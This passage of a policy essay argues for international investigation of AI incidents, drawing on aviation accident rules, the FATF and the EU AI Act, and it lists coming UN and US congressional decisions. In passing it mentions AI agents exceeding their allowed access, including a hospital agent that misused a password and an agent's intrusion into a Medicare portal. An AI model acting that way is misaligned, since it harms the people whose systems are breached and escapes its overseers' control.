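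International aviation rules protect military secrets by excluding military aircraft. States could similarly exempt AI systems in military and intelligence use, and the exemption would not have covered the agents in the Hugging Face breach or the Medicare portal. But military and civilian uses would be harder to separate than in aviation, because a defence ministry may run the same model as a hospital. An investigator who found out why the hospital's agent misused a password would also have found a weakness in the ministry's agent. A state might therefore let its own investigators examine the model and share their conclusions, but refuse access to an international team.

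Balakrishnan would start with scientific cooperation on ways of testing models and with reporting incidents across borders. Neither requires a state to show anyone its models, so his approach is more realistic than asking for inspections at once. However, incident reports still leave the evidence with the developer.

### Most developers are in two countries

Most of the leading AI developers are based in the United States and China, neither of which signed the Finnish–Norwegian call for an international institution. A treaty without them would bind many of the countries where AI systems do damage, but it would leave out most of the countries where the training records are kept.

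Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that "you cannot govern a technology you do not understand," according to IPS Journal. This is a fair objection to detailed global rules, but it is also a good argument for investigations, which are one way governments come to understand a technology that has gone wrong.

In September House Democrats circulated a letter from Ansari urging Trump to lead an international effort on AI rules (Gold, 2026, *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*). Outside the two countries, Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, has endorsed Singapore's convention, and 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed its declaration by 23 November. They argue that responsibility cannot rest only with the countries that build the models, because other countries are using them in public services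 without any say in how companies develop them.

Countries without AI developers do have some leverage, because the companies want to sell to them. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the European Commission has sent questions about safety to around ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some companies in China. Other large markets could also make access to evidence a condition of doing business. If a small country did this alone, the company would probably choose to leave.

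Countries agreed on common rules for aviation investigations even though a few of them design nearly all the large airliners. Those few also gained from the rules. When an American-designed airliner crashes abroad, the United States has the right to send a representative, so it doesn't have to rely on another government's account of what went wrong. A similar rule for AI would have let American investigators take part in Australia's inquiry into the Medicare intrusion. The United States might find such a rule more attractive than a world body with inspectors.

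### Nobody to coordinate

Even governments that wanted such a body would have trouble deciding which officials to send. A former chief of staff at the OECD points out in IPS Journal that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision works because its members are officials with roughly the same responsibilities. AI has no equivalent group. Only a few countries have an AI ministry, and those ministries lack the capacity to investigate companies' conduct.

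The author still thinks that governments can move quickly when they want to. They created the International Energy Agency soon after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering. She argues that in both cases they began by deciding what the new body had to do.

The task force is the more useful example of international rules coming before the national bodies that apply them. In 1989 few countries had a specialised office to collect reports of suspicious payments, and the task force later recommended that countries set one up. ICAO also adopted the first version of Annex 13 in 1951, long before the United States separated its investigators from its transport department. But the United States and other aviation countries already had people who knew how to investigate a crash. For AI, governments would have to train investigators while they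 wrote the rules.

UN bodies are also protective of their mandates. At the Security Council meeting, many members warned the council not to intrude on the work of other UN agencies concerned with AI. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications standards, has begun narrower work. In July, with the backing of 54 governments, it launched a group on how to identify AI agents and establish whom they act for. It is also working on records that auditors can check and ways to suspend an agent. Such standards would help an investigator trace an intruder, but a standards agency cannot decide who has to follow them or who can read the records.

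### Europe's own law

The European Union needs a new body less than most jurisdictions do, if its existing law works. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, calls loss of control over AI one of the most serious security risks and says Europe deals with it through the AI Act. She told the Finnish broadcaster Yle in August that international companies take the EU's rules into account, so Europe is helping to set standards for everyone (Cakirtekin 2026, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*). In October she predicted that countries now unwilling to regulate AI would soon reconsider.

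Virkkunen's own remarks are more cautious than the view that the Act is sufficient. In the August interview, she also stressed the need for international cooperation. In October, she described the recent losses of control as very serious and said that advanced models were becoming harder to evaluate.

The Act also leaves gaps. It does not require anyone independent to establish the cause of an incident, and an agent that harms people only outside Europe, as in the Medicare intrusion, may never come to the Commission's attention. Australia could copy the Act, but would still need an agreement with the United States to get records that OpenAI did not want to hand over. Countries have not yet agreed on whether one has to accept another's evaluation of a model, which would matter if European and American officials examined the same agent and reached different conclusions.

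### Decisions from December to May

The UN General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December 2026. The meeting is meant to build political support for later talks, so it will not create an institution. Governments could use it to say whether they support Singapore's convention, and whether they would share the evidence behind an incident report or only the report itself.

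The new US Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. The House will then adopt its rules, which should settle whether it sets up a select committee on AI, as National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) explains. The rules will also determine which committee chairs can issue subpoenas. Markey and the remaining supporters of the ROOT CAUSE Act will have to reintroduce their bills, and could merge them. A combined bill might take subpoena power and a separate board from Markey's bill, and published criteria for opening a case from the ROOT CAUSE Act. The White House's Super Intelligence Force is due to make recommendations in early February, which should show whether the administration wants anyone outside the government and the companies to see the incident reports it has asked for.

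Governments meet again in May 2027 for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The parliamentarians who support Singapore want the General Assembly to pass a resolution to open negotiations on the convention. The United States and China have no veto in the Assembly, so the talks could begin without their consent. If neither country joined the treaty, its members would have to rely on the demands they could make of American and Chinese companies that sell in their markets.
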